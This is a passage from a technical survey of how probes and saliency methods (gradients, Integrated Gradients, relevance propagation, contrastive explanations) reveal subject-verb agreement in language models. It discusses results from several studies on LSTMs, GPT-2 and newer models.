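Without a probe, encoding 1,000 singular or plural labels takes 1,000 bits if the two are equally common. With a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, each label needs only 0.152 bits, or 152 bits for all of them. If describing that probe takes 50 bits, the total is 202. An equally accurate but more complicated probe that takes 700 bits to describe would bring the total to 852. A low total therefore means that the property is both present in the vectors and easy to read from them.

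Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, report that Voita and Titov used this measure to compare ELMo, an early language model, with a random network. ELMo's vectors gave much shorter messages, even on tasks where the two had very similar accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that the measure is needed to see the difference. By a standard approximation, K depends only on the number of parameters and the number of labels, so with the same linear probe and the same labels it would be identical for both networks, and only the fit could differ.

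Ray Choudhury and Kalra blame the test data for much of the accuracy that probes reach on networks with random weights. They examined 17 datasets for edge probes, which classify a word, a phrase or a pair of them from the vectors alone. In the largest part-of-speech set, 98% of the test items also occurred in the training data, always with the same label, so a probe could get them right from memory. When the researchers removed these items, a linear probe's accuracy fell by a relative 15%, to 82%, on BERT and by 72%, to 17%, on a copy of BERT with random weights. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random networks lost more accuracy than the trained ones.

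The exceptions matter for agreement because one of them tests whether two words are linked in the dependency tree, which is close to testing whether a noun is the subject of a verb. After the removal, a linear probe scored 66.5% on BERT and 62.7% on the random copy in one dataset, and 64.5% and 63.1% in another. A probe with one hidden layer widened the gap to almost 7 points in both. The gaps may be small partly because Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the vectors of the two words before passing them to the probe, which discards information about how the words relate. Still, these results are much better evidence that trained models encode a property of single words than that they encode links between words.

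Pimentel and colleagues also make a more radical argument. The model computes its vectors from the sentence by a fixed procedure, so the vectors cannot hold more information about the subject's number than the sentence itself. If N is the number, S the sentence and h(S) the vectors, then

I(N; h(S)) ≤ I(N; S),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If no two sentences have the same vectors, the two sides are equal, and a network with random weights can satisfy this just as well as a trained one. To ask how much information about number the vectors hold is then to ask how much the text holds. For balanced singular and plural subjects the answer is one bit, and no experiment is needed to find it.

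The argument is sound, but it concerns only the amount of information. People who say that a model encodes number usually mean that later steps can easily read the number, and in that respect a trained network can differ greatly from a random one. Even the amount can vary between layers at a single position. The vector at "cabinet" contains none of that one bit before the first layer and may contain nearly all of it in a higher layer. If one accepts this, a number probe is best understood as a test of where the information is available and how simply it can be read.

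### Grammaticality as a direction

Two studies from 2026 apply simple probes to the broader question of whether a sentence is grammatical. Sentence probability is an awkward measure of grammaticality because it depends on much besides grammar. If models' internal vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that isn't just a difference in probability, that would answer critics who say language models cannot tell the two apart.

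Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. They made the damage crude so that success on subtler errors would be informative. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using the vector at the last token, in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They then tested the probes on BLiMP and other collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and compared the probes' performance with that of the model's average log probability per token.

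On BLiMP as a whole the probe chose the grammatical sentence more often than probability did in every model, from 84% against 79% in the smallest to a lead of only one or two points in OLMo-3-7B. For the two kinds of agreement that matter most here, the results differ:

| Model | Subject-verb agreement: probability | Subject-verb agreement: probe | Reflexive pronouns: probability | Reflexive pronouns: probe |
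|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 79% | 91% | 99% | 96% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 88% | 88% | 99% | 90% |

Some of the probe's lead on subject-verb agreement probably comes from how the probability scores were calculated. The scores are suspiciously low, since GPT-2 did better than all six models on that part of BLiMP in 2019, when it was scored by total log probability. Wang and colleagues used average log probability per token because it had worked better than the total, but it may be a poor choice for agreement because it can favour a verb form merely for splitting into more tokens.

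The probe's advantage over probability is more convincing when the sentences aren't paired. For Llama-3.1-8B on BLiMP, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one was about 0.6 with probability and 0.76 with the probe. Probes trained on English also mostly beat probability in Swedish, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but one was implausible, such as "The actor won the battle" beside "The actor won the award", the probes were worse than probability at picking the plausible one, as expected if they detect grammar rather than plausibility.

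The evidence doesn't settle whether the probe is just detecting probability in another form. Its scores correlate only weakly with log probability on BLiMP (between 0.23 and 0.31), and adding log probability as an extra input brought no consistent improvement. However, Wang and colleagues could recover log probability fairly well from the same vectors, so a probe could in principle use it.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this possibility directly with an even simpler probe on 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. The probe's direction is θ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average vector of the grammatical sentences and μ₀ that of the ungrammatical ones. With vectors centred on zero, the probe classifies a sentence with vector h as grammatical if θ · h is positive. It has nothing to tune and little room to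 learn the task by itself.

Li and Kim's test reverses the usual relation between grammar and probability. They chose grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of sentences and ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth, then evaluated the resulting probe on sentence types it had not seen. A probe that relied on probability would have learned that improbable sentences are grammatical, and should have failed on ordinary test pairs. Instead, accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and it rose by as much as 6 points in some. This is the best evidence so far that the probes detect something other than probability, although the smallest models were less stable.

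Li and Kim fitted the probe to example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested it on the 67 sets in BLiMP. It beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 points on 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model and 94.0% in the largest Qwen3 model. On the same pairs, the probe was up to 13.4 points worse than sentence probability in small models and up to 6.89 points better in large ones. These results are less favourable to probing than those of Wang and colleagues. Li and Kim's probe is cruder, and they always used the last layer, whereas Wang and colleagues picked the best layer, usually near the middle.

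Li and Kim also checked when the signal appears. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error occurs at "likes". Probes fitted to vectors from the word before the error detected no signal, as expected, and probes fitted at the error succeeded in all 25 models on at least some kinds of sentence. A probe fitted to one kind of error often worked on others, but at the word where the error occurs it was on average 14 points more accurate on its own kind.

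That generality makes the direction less useful for identifying cues. The error at "likes" is detectable along this direction, so the model must have retained some information about an earlier plural. But as with "These casseroles disgust Kayla", a single result for the whole sentence cannot show whether the model relied on the noun or on "these".

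## The case from saliency scores

Saliency scores assign a number to every word in a given sentence. In principle, they could therefore show which of the two plural words in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" the model relied on, "these" or "casseroles". Neither the model's choice of verb nor a probe shows this.

The best argument for using them is that they start from the prediction and trace it back to the words, so information that has no effect on the prediction shouldn't affect the scores. Take the cabinet sentence, and let x be the vector with which "keys" enters the model. Let J be the matrix that describes how the final vector h responds to small changes in x. The log ratio of "are" to "is" then responds to x at the rate

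Jᵀ(u_are − u_is).

In the invented case, the subject's number is readable from h but lies at right angles to u_are − u_is. If "keys" has no other effect on h, this rate is zero, and so is a saliency score based on it. That score is correct if the question is whether the model uses the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are".

Most saliency methods also require no extra training, so there is no probe that could have learned the task on its own. And unlike a probe's average accuracy, saliency scores can help explain individual mistakes. If the model writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the scores may show whether "cabinet" outweighed "keys" or "keys" hardly counted.

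Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, goes further and claims that such scores directly determine the reasoning behind a decision. "Directly" is too strong, because each saliency method replaces a complicated computation with a simpler one in a different way.

### Gradients

Let s be the output that needs explaining, for example the model's score for "are", and let xᵢ be the vector for word i. The simplest method computes the gradient

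gᵢ = ∂s / ∂xᵢ.

This is a list of slopes, one for each number in xᵢ. Each slope measures how fast s would rise if that number increased slightly. A word whose vector has 1,000 numbers therefore gets 1,000 slopes, and researchers have to combine them into one score. One option is to add up their absolute values:

‖gᵢ‖₁ = Σₖ |gᵢₖ|.

The other is to multiply each slope by the number it belongs to and add up the products, which gives the method called gradient times input:

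gᵢ · xᵢ = Σₖ gᵢₖ xᵢₖ.

Suppose a word has the vector (2, 1) and the slopes (0.5, −0.4). The first score is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the second is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Only the second can be negative, so only the second can distinguish a word that favours "are" from one that works against it. Ding and Koehn tried both kinds of score on language models and chose the second kind because the first did much worse.

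*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as an estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact if s is a linear function of the input. If s is nonlinear, the gradient at the actual sentence may give a poor estimate of that change. The product can also be zero for a word to which the model is very sensitive, if the word's vector is perpendicular to its gradient.

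### Averaging over noise or along a path

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, worked with image classifiers and noticed that the slopes can vary sharply between two images that look identical to a person. A slope at one exact point may then be a meaningless local wobble. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input several times and average the gradients:

ĝᵢ = (1/n) Σₘ gᵢ(x + εₘ),

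where n is the number of noisy copies and each εₘ is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, and the best noise level depended on the image. Ding and Koehn used 30 copies for language models.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's results mainly by eye, since nobody knows the true importance of each pixel. Their evidence is therefore mainly that the results look plausible. With text, adding noise to a word vector also usually produces a vector that matches no word, so the average includes scores for inputs that the model never received in training.

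The gradient can also be zero for an input that mattered, because the output has stopped responding to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because of x. The gradient therefore fails their proposed requirement that whenever an input and a reference point differ in one feature and lead to different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score.

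Their own method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and collects the slopes along the way:

IGᵢₖ = (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) ∫₀¹ [∂s/∂xᵢₖ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For text, the baseline can be a sequence of zero vectors. In practice, an average over points on the line replaces the integral, with between 20 and 300 points according to Sundararajan and colleagues. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector.

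The scores for all words together equal s(x) − s(x′), a property called completeness. It makes the baseline important. Suppose the log ratio of "are" to "is" is 1.5 for the full sentence and −0.5 for the zero vectors, so that without any words the model leans towards "is". The scores then add up to 2.0, and none of them includes the initial lean. (Researchers have studied such default answers with contextual decomposition, a related method.)

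### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the words. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule

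Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the share that unit j has received, aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer below and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. If unit j has a share of 4 and receives inputs of 3 and −1, which add up to 2, it passes on 4 × 3/2 = 6 to the first unit and 4 × (−1)/2 = −2 to the second. The total stays at 4.

Hao illustrates the idea with a person who has two jobs and pays tax on her combined income. If she earns 600 from one job and 400 from the other and keeps 800 after tax, it is natural to attribute 480 of that to the first job and 320 to the second, whatever the tax rules are. In a network, constant terms called biases also get a share of the output, so the words' scores may not add up to all of it.

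Bach and colleagues stress that they define a set of constraints, which different rules can satisfy with different results. In a transformer, for example, the attention step multiplies a vector of information from an earlier word by a weight that determines how much of it to take. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compare two ways of dividing the credit between the weight and the vector. The older one treats the weight as a constant and gives all the credit to the vector. A newer variant, AttnLRP, gives half to each and traces the weight's half back to the words that produced the weight. In the cabinet sentence, the older rule would credit "keys" for the information that attention takes from it, but not for its effect on the weight.

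The families of methods overlap. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks with only piecewise linear operations, as long as it also assigns relevance to the biases. Transformers and LSTMs contain other operations, such as products of two signals, so the two methods can give different scores in those networks.

### Two plural cues where one would do

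In an example from Ding and Koehn, a transformer continues "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" with "are". The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients distribute importance differently across the words, although the model and the prediction are the same. This disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of the methods is wrong.

Take the opening "These casseroles", with two plural words. Let x₁ be the strength with which "these" registers as plural and x₂ the strength for "casseroles", and suppose that the model's preference for "disgust" over "disgusts" is

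f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

Either word alone gives the full preference of 1, and so do both together. The actual sentence is the point (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the level where f goes flat, so both slopes are 0. Gradient times input is therefore 0 for both words. Deleting "these" changes the input to (0, 1) and deleting "casseroles" changes it to (1, 0), and f is still 1 in both cases. Integrated Gradients follows the points (α, α) from the baseline to the sentence. Both slopes are 1 up to α = 0.5 and 0 after that, so each word gets the average slope, 0.5.

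| Method | "these" | "casseroles" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting the word | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SmoothGrad gives the words a little credit because about 8% of the noisy copies fall below the level where f goes flat. With much less noise, its scores would be practically zero. Relevance propagation's scores depend on how the network computes f. If the network computes it as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), both words get 0 and the bias gets all the credit.

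Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network with this behaviour to argue that gradients and deletions fail in such cases. Both methods do fail to show how the preference arose compared with a blank input, but their zeros are correct answers to other questions. The gradient is zero because no small change to either word would affect the choice. The deletion scores are zero because neither word is necessary as long as the other is present. Scores of 0.5 each fairly divide the total rise from 0 to 1 between two words with identical roles.

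Even that division depends on the choice of path. A path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then x₂ would give all the credit to "these", and its scores would also add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Suppose instead that the weaker word sets the limit, so that f = min(x₁, x₂), and the sentence is at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives 1 to the first word and 0 to the second. Another method adds the words one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever word is added second gets all the credit, so each word averages 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of these results "somewhat subjective".

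Because "these" and "casseroles" both mark the plural, a score of zero for "casseroles" doesn't show that the model ignores subjects, and a score of 0.5 doesn't show that it distinguishes the subject from "these". Deleting both words at once would at least show that the preference depends on the pair. A better solution is to choose sentences in which only one word marks the plural, such as "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet".

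It also helps to explain the log ratio of "are" to "is" rather than the probability of "are". Suppose the log ratio starts at zero and two cues each add 5 to it. One cue alone brings the probability of "are" (counting only these two verbs) to 99.3%, and the second raises it by less than one point. Deleting either cue therefore barely changes the probability, but it lowers the log ratio by 5. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues similarly advised explaining the value before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. This removes the saturation at the output, but not any that occurs inside the network, as in f.

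### Which words an LSTM relied on

Hao used relevance propagation to find out whether an LSTM matches verbs with their subjects or gets the verb form right by accident. The network was Gulordava and colleagues' English model, and the sentences came from Marvin and Linzen's templates, cut off before the verb. Hao started the propagation from the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, such as "are" and "is", so a word with a positive relevance score favours the first form.

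For each template, Hao compared the LSTM's accuracy with the share of sentences in which the subject had the largest score in absolute value.

| Example, with the verb to predict at the end | Verb correct | Subject scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The mechanic said the manager laughs | 96% | 55% |
| The manager that the skater admires | 90% | 54% |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87% | 46% |
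| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |
| The senator knows many different foreign languages and is | 81% | 23% |

Over all ten templates (two more leave out "that"), the correlation between the two measures was 0.65, so the LSTM tended to choose the verb more accurately on the kinds of sentence where the subject stood out. In most templates, the other noun's score was closer to the subject's when the LSTM made a mistake. How often a word occurred in the training text was almost unrelated to its score. Hao concludes that the LSTM's success on agreement is not due to spurious correlations.

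The correlation should be interpreted cautiously because it is based on ten data points and the templates differ in length. "The senators" has only two words, so the subject would have the higher score half the time by chance, and 65% isn't far above that. Longer openings have more words that can outscore the subject, and they also tend to be harder. But length can't explain everything, because the subject scores highest in 55% of openings like "The mechanic said the manager", which has five words, and in 16% of those like "The officers that the parents hate", which has six.

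The surgeon sentences are the closest to the cabinet example. The subject had the top score in only 32% of them and the other noun in 28%, although the LSTM chose the right verb 84% of the time. This weakens the case less than it seems to, because a correct choice requires only that the contributions in favour of the right verb outweigh those against it, and the largest single contribution can come from a word that favours the wrong verb. Still, the case would be much stronger if the subject consistently had the top score.

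Some of the other high scores have good explanations. In "The farmers smile and swim", the LSTM relied heavily on "smile" and "and". Two verbs joined by "and" normally share a subject, so copying the number of the first verb is a sound strategy, and it led to 99% accuracy. "Smile" is a same-feature word but not the grammatical cue. Without the two templates of this kind, the correlation calculated from Hao's percentages rises to about 0.9, although excluding templates after seeing the results inflates this figure.

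It is more puzzling that "the" often scored as high as the noun after it, since it is the same in the singular and the plural. Hao suggests that it adjusts how much the noun counts. This is more believable given that Hao also found that capitalising the first word of each sentence raised accuracy on the surgeon template from 65% to 84%. Perhaps this is because "The" almost always begins a sentence in the training text and so hints at which noun is the subject. The article may therefore help to identify the cue. The scores could also be an artefact of the propagation rules, but Hao didn't test this.

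On "The officers that the parents hate", the nearer noun "parents" and its verb "hate" mostly had higher saliency scores than the subject "officers", even when the LSTM chose correctly. Hao accepts that the network can't handle this construction and that its small advantage over chance comes from irrelevant words. The scores are consistent with the network's behaviour here, which supports the method.

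Saliency can show that the subject influenced a model's prediction even when the model chose the wrong verb, which a test score would miss. In sentences such as "The manager that the skater likes", the subject outscored the other noun even when the LSTM got the verb wrong. This seemed to contradict the general pattern, but the exception disappeared when Hao left out "like" as the word to predict. The LSTM was biased towards "like", probably because the word can also be a preposition, and this bias outweighed the subject's influence. In this construction, the LSTM never made the opposite mistake of choosing "likes".

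Hao's scores also fit the probing results of Giulianelli and colleagues. In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, their probes could no longer reliably decode the subject's number after an attractor. If the subject and the attractor contribute equally in opposite directions, their contributions cancel out.

### Why "are" and not "is"?

A plain saliency score for "are" reflects more than agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", but also a higher probability than "banana" and "quickly". The last word, "cabinet", can account for much of this, since it signals that a verb may follow. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that ordinary saliency methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction. For "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from", that word is "from".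 But "dog" matters more in explaining why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" matters more when the alternative is "walking".

They therefore explain the difference between two outputs. For gradient times input, the contrastive score is

Sᵢ = [∂(s_are − s_is) / ∂xᵢ] · xᵢ,

which is the same as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

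| Word | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| keys | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| to | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| the | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| cabinet | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

"Cabinet" has the highest score for "are" because it makes both verbs likely. Contrasting the verbs removes this shared effect and shows that "keys" favours "are" and "cabinet" favours "is". The difference s_are − s_is is the log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, so the contrastive scores explain exactly the choice that agreement tests measure. Hao started from the same difference in 2020.

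Yin and Neubig also defined contrastive versions of the gradient's norm and of erasure, which replaces a word's vector with zeros and measures the change in the output. (Value Zeroing, a newer method, removes a word's contribution inside the attention step instead.) They tested all three contrastive scores on 12 of the BLiMP sets, with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. For each sentence, a program identified the word that determines the right form, such as the verb's subject. They ranked the words by score and averaged the reciprocal of the identified word's rank, so first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and third as 1/3.

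Averaged over the 12 sets, all three contrastive methods did better than their ordinary versions in both models. The gains were mostly small. For GPT-2, gradient times input rose from 0.58 to 0.64, while a random order already reached 0.58 because the openings are so short. The results for agreement with GPT-2 are more revealing:

| BLiMP set | Random order | Gradient times input: plain | Gradient times input: contrastive | Erasure: plain | Erasure: contrastive |
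|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular plural subjects | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Irregular plural subjects | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Subject and verb with an attractor between | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Reflexive pronouns, number | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Reflexive pronouns, gender | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

In the first two sets, the subject usually stands right before the verb. Plain gradient times input did better there than the contrastive version, but a method that always picks the preceding word would do well too. When an attractor came between subject and verb, the plain method scored below a random ordering and the contrastive one scored well above it. In GPT-2, the gain from contrast generally grew with the distance between the cue and the target. For GPT-Neo this pattern was weaker, and with erasure the gain shrank with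 distance.

Contrastive erasure is nearly perfect for reflexive pronouns. For example, it ranks "teenagers" as the most important word for predicting "themselves" rather than "herself". But it barely beats a random order on the attractor sentences, so its success with one kind of agreement doesn't carry over to another. These comparisons also measure plausibility, since a method scores well when it picks out the grammatical cue. When GPT-2 chose the wrong form, neither the contrastive nor the non-contrastive version matched the cue consistently better, and there is no reason to expect that the model relies on the cue when it makes a mistake.

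### Predicting the model's choice

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the scores help people predict what a model will do. They recruited ten graduate students in machine learning and gave them sentence openings with two possible next words, such as "is" and "are" or "black" and "green". The students guessed which word GPT-2 rated more likely, sometimes with the help of saliency scores. GPT-2's choice matched the actual text in exactly half of the cases, so the students couldn't succeed just by picking the correct word. They made 4,000 guesses in total.

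| Help given | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% |

Contrast improved the guesses by about 1.5 percentage points, which was borderline significant (p = 0.050). The students found contrastive scores useful more often than non-contrastive ones, especially for erasure (64.9% compared with 46.5%). But when GPT-2 was wrong, their guesses were little better than chance, whichever scores they saw. Explanations would be most valuable in these cases, because knowledge of English no longer leads to the right guess.

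Another of their experiments provides evidence on whether a model treats number as a property shared by many words. They took frequent words as predictions, compared each with 10,000 alternatives and grouped those with similar saliency scores across 500 sentences. With the plural verb "go" as the prediction, one group consisted mainly of singular verbs such as "causes", "looks" and "needs". With "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". GPT-2 apparently uses much the same parts of the context to reject many singular verbs, which would be surprising if it had learned a separate association for each.

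The evidence is indirect, though, because for a given sentence the contrastive gradient depends on the alternative only through its output vector u, so alternatives with similar output vectors automatically get similar scores. Yin and Neubig partly addressed this by looking up the nearest neighbours of the words' vectors. The neighbours of "doesn" (from "doesn't") include both singular and plural verbs, so general vector similarity doesn't explain the group. The shared property may still lie in how the model stores verbs rather than how it processes subjects.

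### From GPT-2 to LLaMA-3

LSTMs and GPT-2 are very different from the models of 2026. Arras and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to GPT-2, BERT and LLaMA-3, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2024, but LLaMA-3 is also an older model by now. Much recent work on agreement inside language models, such as Yao and colleagues' study of Pythia, uses interventions instead.

Arras and colleagues used natural sentences because most existing tests consist of short templates. They explained the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, and compared gradient methods with relevance propagation, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit, which divides the output among words by following the attention steps. Earlier evaluations had found that each of the last three outperformed its competitors, but nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with the other two.

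ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the output of the feed-forward blocks between attention steps back to the words. It assigns their contribution to the layer where it arises, which could matter for agreement. Nearly all the components that Yao and colleagues located in a Pythia model were neurons in these blocks, not attention heads. If those neurons contribute much to agreement, ALTI-Logit may assign a large part of the contribution to the layers and too little to "keys".

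Arras and colleagues mainly test saliency methods. They treat the verb's subject as the correct answer and measure, for example, what share of the positive scores falls on it. Hao instead takes the method as given and draws conclusions about the model. If LLaMA-3 completes "The keys to the cabinets" by relying on "cabinets", a method that correctly shows this would lose points on Arras and colleagues' benchmark, while one that always favours subjects would score well.

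## Can saliency scores be trusted to find the cue?

To test a saliency method, researchers need to know which words a prediction depended on. Asking people to mark these words is expensive, and a model may rely on words that people overlook. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give the surname "Kolstad" as an example. In a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of its 13 occurrences are in posts about electronics, so a network that sorts posts by topic probably learns to associate the name with electronics. One saliency method marked the name as important, but the human annotator did not.

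Poerner and colleagues therefore used subject-verb agreement as their test. The subject determines the verb's number however far away it is, so a network that gets nearly every verb right presumably uses the subject. A parser can find the subject automatically. The test also leaves sentences intact, whereas tests that delete words give the model broken input.

### The pointing game

They trained four recurrent networks on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. The networks predicted only the number of the next verb, so they were not language models. For each correct prediction, a saliency method got a point if it gave the subject the highest score. In a looser version, the top word only had to be a noun or present-tense verb with the predicted number. That version also works for wrong predictions, where the highest score should go to a word that suggests the wrong number.

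These are some of the results for the LSTM:

| Method | Subject on top, correct predictions | Predicted number on top, correct predictions | Predicted number on top, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 63% | 73% | 19% |
| Gradient times input | 73% | 81% | 46% |
| Integrated Gradients | 78% | 83% | 46% |
| Erasing one word | 86% | 89% | 46% |
| Relevance propagation | 86% | 91% | 52% |
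| Always the word before the verb | 66% | 76% | 25% |
| Random word | 27% | 33% | 12% |

Always choosing the word before the verb finds the subject in about 66% of the sentences, so this is a better baseline than random choice, which finds it in 27%. The length of the gradient vector did worse than this rule. Relevance propagation did well on all four networks (86% to 91%), and Poerner and colleagues recommend it together with DeepLIFT, a similar method that compares each unit's activation with its value for a blank input. Their own method did badly on agreement. It tests the network on pieces of at most six words, so it can't detect a link between words that are further apart.

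The test assumes that the subject is the right answer, which isn't always true. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb should be plural, but it is not a noun. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the percentages imprecise but argue that they still allow a fair comparison between methods. That is reasonable as long as no method favours nouns regardless of what the network does.

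### The same test for language models

Ding and Koehn applied the idea to language models. They trained an LSTM, a transformer and a QRNN (a recurrent network that first processes short windows of words) on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. The models had between 154 and 247 million parameters. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, each combined with the input by multiplication, on four sets of sentence openings:

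| Set | Target | Material | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB | verb | newspaper sentences with at least one attractor | 1,448 |
| Syneval | verb | the harder templates of Marvin and Linzen | 6,280 |
| CoNLL | pronoun | documents, cut at 512 words | 586 |
| Winobias | pronoun | templates with one male and one female noun | 1,000 |

Language models pose a problem that Poerner and colleagues' networks did not. After "At the polling station people", a language model may predict "vote". The verb is plural because of "people", but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". A saliency method that scores "polling station" highest is therefore correct, but it would fail a test about agreement.

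Ding and Koehn therefore removed the model's final layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, and trained a new linear layer that predicts only "singular" or "plural", or for pronouns "masculine" or "feminine". The rest of the model stayed as it was. The scores then explain

(w_plural − w_singular) · h,

where h is the last vector and the two w's are the weights of the new layer. Anything in h that distinguishes "vote" from "sing" but not plural from singular should have little effect on this quantity.

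The new layer may read number from a direction in h that the model's own output doesn't depend on. The saliency scores would then explain the probe's decision but not the model's choice of verb. Contrastive scores, which Yin and Neubig introduced a year later, avoid this problem because they use the model's own output vectors.

### Does the right noun score higher?

Let ψ(w) be the saliency score of word w. When the probe predicts the correct number or gender, the scores pass Ding and Koehn's plausibility test if

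max ψ(same-feature nouns) > max ψ(attractors).

When the prediction is wrong, the inequality must go the other way, because the scores should then show what misled the model. These are the shares of openings that passed:

| Model and method | PTB | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 45% | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78% | 95% | 80% | 98% |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 82% | 89% | 59% | 88% |
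| QRNN, plain gradient | 46% | 51% | 67% | 24% |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 58% | 71% | 50% | 79% |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 70% | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 55% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 73% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

(The QRNN's 67% on CoNLL doesn't fit the separate figures of 64% for correct and 55% for wrong predictions, so one of the three is probably a misprint.)

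A random choice would pass about half the time, and the plain gradient did worse than that for the LSTM on every set. SmoothGrad was the best method for the transformer throughout. The transformer's lead over the recurrent networks was largest on CoNLL, where the cue can be hundreds of words away. Ding and Koehn suspect that the gradient signal fades as it passes back through many steps of a recurrent network, while attention gives the transformer a direct connection.

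Including the wrong predictions makes the test much harder to pass by accident. When the score was the length of the gradient vector, an option Ding and Koehn rejected, SmoothGrad on the LSTM passed the test for 27% of the correct predictions on Syneval and 96% of the wrong ones. It mostly gave the same noun the highest score, usually the attractor, whatever the model had predicted. SmoothGrad with multiplication passed for 95% of both, so its scores did track the model's predictions.

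These tests don't show whether saliency scores identify the grammatical cue. On PTB and CoNLL, any noun with the right feature counts, even one unrelated to the target. On Winobias there is no grammatical cue to find, since "The bride examined the son for injuries because" can continue with "she" or "he". Ding and Koehn count the feminine as correct, and the transformer's probe predicted the masculine 78% of the time. The 99% therefore shows only that the higher score went to the noun whose gender matched the prediction.

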